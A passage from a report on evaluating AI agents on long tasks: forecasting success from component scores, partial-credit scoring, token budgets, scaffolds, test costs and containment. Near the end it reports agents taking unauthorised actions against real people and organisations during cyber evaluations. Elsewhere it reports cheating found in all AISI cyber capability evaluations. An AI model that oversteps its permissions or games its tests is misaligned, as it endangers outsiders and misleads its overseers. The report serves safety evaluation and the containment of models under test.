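An agent whose combined ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. Because the formula gives the model and the scaffold separate values, it can predict how a known model will do with a known scaffold even if nobody has tested them together. On two benchmarks, its predictions for such new pairs scored 0.93 and 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from each task's average success rate scored 0.85 and 0.84.

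For an entirely new benchmark, Ge and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from the text of the task, its tests and its solution. The best predictions scored 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.91 for a version fitted to the actual results. The method can't predict results for a model or scaffold missing from the data, so it can't forecast the next generation. It also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which Ge and colleagues caution may stop being true as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds.

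Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use trends to forecast how future models will perform. They predict a model's general rating from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. In February 2025, they forecast that by the start of 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available methods. These forecasts differ by 33 points, so even a correct prediction about a model leaves a lot of uncertainty about what an agent built on it can do.

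When no end-to-end results exist, some researchers use expert judgement to connect scores on the parts to success on the whole task. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a harmful scenario into steps and choose a relevant benchmark for each. They then ask experts how likely someone would be to succeed at a step with help from a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. A simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainty into an overall risk.

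Like anyone who sets milestones, Murray and colleagues must choose how finely to divide a task. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark. But a detailed list leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole task would have considered. Two experts may also imagine different ways of doing the same step, in which case their combined estimates don't describe any one coherent attempt. The researchers therefore stop dividing a step when dividing it further would add more error than it removes.

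As a check, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot a wrong probability for a single step, but the check involved only one reviewer and did not test whether the combined estimate was right.

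## Designing tests that reveal a jump

Estimates based on separate parts of a task can miss a jump, and repeated failures on the whole task give little warning of one. Some evaluators therefore test the same model on parts, partial sequences and whole tasks. Irregular's cyber tests have three such levels, so its staff can see where a model starts to fail.

Trip planning shows how the middle level helps. Suppose an agent gets each of four steps (searching, comparing, adding up and booking) right 95% of the time when it does them alone. It completes the first two steps together 90% of the time, and the last two equally often, as the product rule predicts. The same rule predicts that it will complete the whole task 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 45% of the time, the trouble probably lies in the handoff between the two halves. The agent may be forgetting a requirement from the first half,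 or its own notes may be messier than the ones the tester supplied when testing the second half alone. Testing only the single steps and the whole task would not have narrowed the problem down to the handoff.

*Mind2Act World* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robots, with tests of judgement, of physical action and of the two combined.

### Partial credit

Pass-or-fail marking works badly on long tasks that agents can't yet finish. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, dropped it because an agent that achieves nothing and one that misses only a final check would both score zero. Each task now has an average of about 27 checkpoints. Agents can take different routes, so the benchmark compares the computer's final state with all the checkpoints, regardless of the order in which the agent reached them.

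Partial credit can mean several things. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather and present information from the web, reports four scores for the same work. The example below applies all four to an invented task with three checkpoints, where the agent gets 2 of 2 items right at the first, 2 of 2 at the second and 1 of 6 at the third.

| Score | How it works | Result |
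|---|---|---|
| Complete success | Every item must be right | 0% |
| Successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every item right | 67% |
| Average completion of checkpoints | Mean of 100%, 100% and 17% | 72% |
| Share of items | 5 of 10 items right | 50% |

The last score is lower because it gives more weight to checkpoints with many items. All four scores are valid, but a reader who sees only "partial credit" can't tell whether this agent is half finished or nearly three-quarters finished.

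An average can also hide a step that blocks everything, as in the ten-stage laboratory workflow, so it helps to report the pass rate for each checkpoint too. Setting a threshold can make the problem worse. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) scores each subtask from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average, and counts the task as resolved if the average reaches a set level. Its successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, sets that level at 95%. With 20 equally weighted subtasks, an agent that misses only one still reaches 95%, even if the one it missed was the final goal. In the earlier benchmark, designers can give the final goal more weight. If it counted five times as much as each of the other 19 subtasks, an agent that missed only the goal would get 79%.

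Partial scores from different tasks are hard to compare. In one *Mind2Act World* task, the robot earns credit for each item it puts on the correct meal tray, but succeeds fully only if it completes every order and retrieves the trays. Other tasks give credit for different things, so the benchmark compares systems within each task rather than across tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* judges its checkpoints with code where it can and leaves about 12% of the total score to AI judges, which answer yes-or-no questions. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites an earlier web benchmark, Odysseys, in which scoring by checkpoints matched people's judgments more closely than asking a judge for one overall verdict.

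### Rating the difficulty of each step

A tester can also rate the steps before any model attempts them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for doing this with simulated cyberattacks. Designers divide each scenario into steps and score the difficulty of five capabilities at each step, usually from 0 to 10, using written descriptions of what each score means. A sixth capability, planning and coordination, gets one score for the whole scenario. A task scored below 4 is easy enough that a newcomer to security research could usually manage it, while one scored 9 or more requires top experts.

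The capability scores within a step, c₁ to cₙ, combine as follows:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

The subtraction removes the effect of capabilities that the step doesn't need, because those score 0 and e⁰ is 1. A step that scores 3.0 on one capability and 1.9 on another comes out at 3.2, and a step that scores 3.0 on both comes out at 3.7. The hardest capability therefore mostly determines the result, and the others add a little.

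Irregular uses the same formula to combine the step scores into a scenario score, then adds one-fifth of the planning score. In its worked example of ten steps, the two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0, and planning scores 4.2. The scenario scores 5.4, with 0.84 coming from planning and the rest from the steps. Every step is in the easy band, but the scenario is in the medium band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9.

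Combining scores under SOLVE+ is very different from multiplying success rates. If two steps each succeed half the time, the chance of finishing both is 25%, and with ten such steps it falls to about 0.1%. Under SOLVE+, two steps scored 3.0 give 3.7 before planning, and ten give 5.3. Someone reading the SOLVE+ total will focus mostly on the hardest step, while someone multiplying success rates will also consider the number of steps.

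The two are closer mathematically than they look. Under the product rule, the logarithms of the success rates add up:

−ln(P) = −ln(p₁) − ln(p₂) − … − ln(pₙ)

Even leaving planning aside, the two methods may rank scenarios differently. They would give nearly the same order if each step's −ln(p) were proportional to e raised to its SOLVE+ score, but nothing guarantees that relationship. SOLVE+ scores describe difficulty for people, so a 5.4 can't be converted into a model's chance of success without test results. A model may easily complete a step that requires an expert yet be unable to complete one that a newcomer could do. Irregular's difficulty labels for FrontierCyber were a similarly poor guide to difficulty for models.

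The separate planning score is probably the most interesting part for anyone worried about jumps, because the product rule does not account for the work of coordinating a long task. Irregular caps the planning score's contribution at two points, which it calls its current best estimate. It also recommends reporting each step's score beside the total, since two scenarios with the same total can have quite different hard steps. The system is still at version 0.5, and its announcement does not compare the scores with where models failed.

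### Testing the costliest stages

With a limited budget, an evaluator can't test every step equally well. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for cyber evaluations, evaluators examine whole attacks, find the stages that take attackers the most effort, and focus tests on those stages. A model that greatly reduces the effort needed for one of them changes which attacks are practical.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 hours in one stage and 10 in each of four others. A model that cuts the long stage to a tenth of its length reduces the project to 46 hours. The same improvement in one of the short stages reduces the project only to 91 hours. Testing each stage in isolation might show equal gains.

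This works best when a person does the project with a model's help. If the model works alone, a ten-hour stage that it can't do will stop it just as a 60-hour one would. The slowest stage for people may not be the slowest for AI, and once a model speeds up one stage, another becomes the bottleneck. Tests chosen this way therefore need revising as models improve.

### How much text a model may use

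An agent can fail a long task because the tester stopped it too early. Its token budget limits how much text it can read and write, and so how long it can explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much this limit matters.

The evaluation covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The models all used the same simple scaffold, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier parts with a summary that the model wrote. A model could submit up to 999 answers in an attempt, but an AI judge ended the attempt if the model kept repeating itself. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, the scaffold reported whether each answer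 was right (or gave a partial score, for the medical benchmark), and in the other five it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond what published evaluations typically allow.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
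| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect generous starting budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, where a model can't run anything to check its answer, extra text hardly helped at any budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gains have a spread of about 11 points either way.

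McFadyen and colleagues also looked at earlier results from AISI's cyber tests. All ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Three of the five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, were also still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got about as far as it could and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

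The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks. They also solved those tasks more reliably on five of the benchmarks, but needed less text on only four. Much of the improvement therefore appears on hard tasks, which often need large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can miss more of a new model's ability than it missed of the old one's.

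On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that seemed to double every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three at the larger one.

A token limit affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions, though there was a lot of variation around this trend. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10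 million would have seen only failures.

### Comparing models across budgets

A fixed token budget can create a jump as well as hide one. If a model needs 12 million tokens to finish a task and its successor needs 9 million, a test with a limit of 10 million will show the success rate rising from 0% to 100%. The older model can do the task too, but it needs a third more tokens. Raising the limit to 15 million would produce the same jump in the older model's results.

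McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tokens used, and comparing models over the same wide range of budgets under the same rules. Each point on the curve shows the share of attempts that had succeeded by that number of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can achieve. They treat growth as weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point at the current rate. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also argues for such curves and wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

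METR (2026) points out that a single score is good enough when extra spending makes little difference. That seems right for HealthBench, at least with this scaffold. The claim that newer models gain more from large budgets also has exceptions. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because spending the tokens differently might have raised the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate rose from 42% with one attempt to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the split budget. Tasks that build up work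 over many steps seem to need long attempts.

Feedback also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the models learned whether each one was right, but only 9 when they didn't. This feedback is realistic when a program can check the result, as it often can in software, but much less so for a scientist who won't know for months whether an experiment was well designed. Even without feedback, the researchers gave credit if any of a model's answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

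### Choosing the scaffold and the tasks

McFadyen and colleagues used the same scaffold for every model, which keeps the comparison fair, but their scores are only a lower limit on what each model can do. Building the best scaffold for each model gets closer to the maximum, but the evaluator then can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's joint study with Irregular, could not precisely separate the contributions of model and scaffold either, but it found that newer models made better use of large budgets with the same type of scaffold.

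The problem is worse when systems work in different ways. *Mind2Act World* gives agents four times as much simulated time as it gives models that control the robot directly, and it limits agents to 150 decisions. Those rules may be sensible for each kind of system, but they also affect any comparison between the two.

Evaluators must also choose whether to plant a route through a task. If they do, they know that the task is possible, but they may be measuring whether the model can find the route they had in mind. AISI's Zero Energy range had no planted route, which made the Astra models' success more convincing. If every model had failed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because there might have been no route through the network.

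Private tasks keep the answers out of training data. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems. But outsiders can't check whether a private task is fair or whether a success was genuine. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from cheating during the test, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of successful attempts.

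Human results can show whether a task is hard and for whom. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused security puzzles from an earlier experiment at the research organisation RAND. People had almost never solved the harder puzzles, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet or Opus 4.6, solved every one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The people who ran it used no real security knowledge in their instructions.

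The tasks were unchanged, but this large jump doesn't come from the model alone, because the earlier participants had a chatbot that gave advice, while Claude Code could act by itself. Repeating only the chatbot experiment with the newer models might have shown much less improvement. Human baselines are therefore most useful when the tester also runs the model without a person, since the person may be limiting the result.

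Sperisen and colleagues conclude that puzzles and passive networks are becoming too easy, and that tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests are more complicated and expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. If a model fails against one team and succeeds against another, the difference may be due more to the teams than to the model. Evaluators would have to keep the defenders' skill roughly constant to track progress across models, which is difficult if the defenders learn from each exercise or start using better AI.

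Evaluators also need to retest a model when it changes, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview showed, or when its scaffold improves. In October 2024, AISI said it had focused on systems likely to match or exceed the best existing ones. That is a reasonable use of limited staff, but if evaluators use scores on component skills to identify those systems, they may skip a checkpoint with ordinary scores that has just become able to finish a long task.

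### What realistic tests cost

A single attempt is often cheap. In AISI's joint study with Irregular, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. The expense comes from needing many tasks and several attempts at each. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation of 107 tasks with five attempts each and 50 million tokens per attempt, or up to 27 billion tokens for one model. At $10 per attempt, the full evaluation would cost about $5,000.

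Even then, five attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate on a single task. AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to measure success rates precisely. The Last Ones is only one task, so more attempts at it would not show how a model would do on a different network.

Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to choose a budget. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of three spending limits, and every attempt uses its full allowance. A limit of $2 per attempt produces one success, at a cost of $200. A limit of $10 produces 20 successes at $50 each, and a limit of $40 produces 25 at $160 each. Many evaluators would choose the $10 limit because it has the lowest cost per success. But the $40 limit produces five more successes, which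 could matter if the task is dangerous and an attacker has plenty of money.

Researchers are also trying to learn more from short runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but that it is hard to predict which new tasks a model will be able to do. Short runs may therefore show that a model is better without showing that it has made a jump. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends testing where the estimates are already precise or stable and shifts the effort to where they are still uncertain.

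Human labour is harder to reduce. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* notes that good reference solutions become slower and more expensive to collect and check as tasks get longer. AISI needed five months to build the Zero Energy range, and an evaluator who takes that long over each new range can easily fall behind models that improve in the meantime.

Each attempt also needs a clean environment. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. A tester who missed this would credit the later model with the earlier one's work and wrongly treat the two attempts as independent. Resetting a whole network with users and defenders takes much more work than resetting a small puzzle.

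### Containing the model under test

The more realistic a test is, the more harm a model can do if it acts outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from July 2026. AISI was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges, and had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because a person outside the institute noticed and rejected the most serious attempt.

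The test's design contributed to this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without overstepping its limits. Agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain every case. Still, the same problem could arise with other very hard tasks, because evaluators looking for the limits of a model's ability often set tasks that may be impossible for it.

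AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened control of internet access, added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and reviewed the design of its tests and their environments. It also promised to check that tasks are correctly specified and that a model can solve them by the intended route. That check is harder to apply to a range like Zero Energy, which has no intended route. With help from the NCSC, AISI finished this first phase in time to resume most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

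The pause was itself a problem, because it was still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new controls may also make some results harder to compare with earlier ones. A model without open internet access can't download the same tools, so a lower score on a restricted range could be due to the restriction.

In November, the Australian government published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, use login details that expire quickly, and practise shutting a test down. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. This fits the experience of AISI, which had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone.

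AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Containment can therefore become outdated, just as a benchmark can. If a new model is far more capable than its component scores suggested, testers may find out while it is running in an environment they built for its predecessor.
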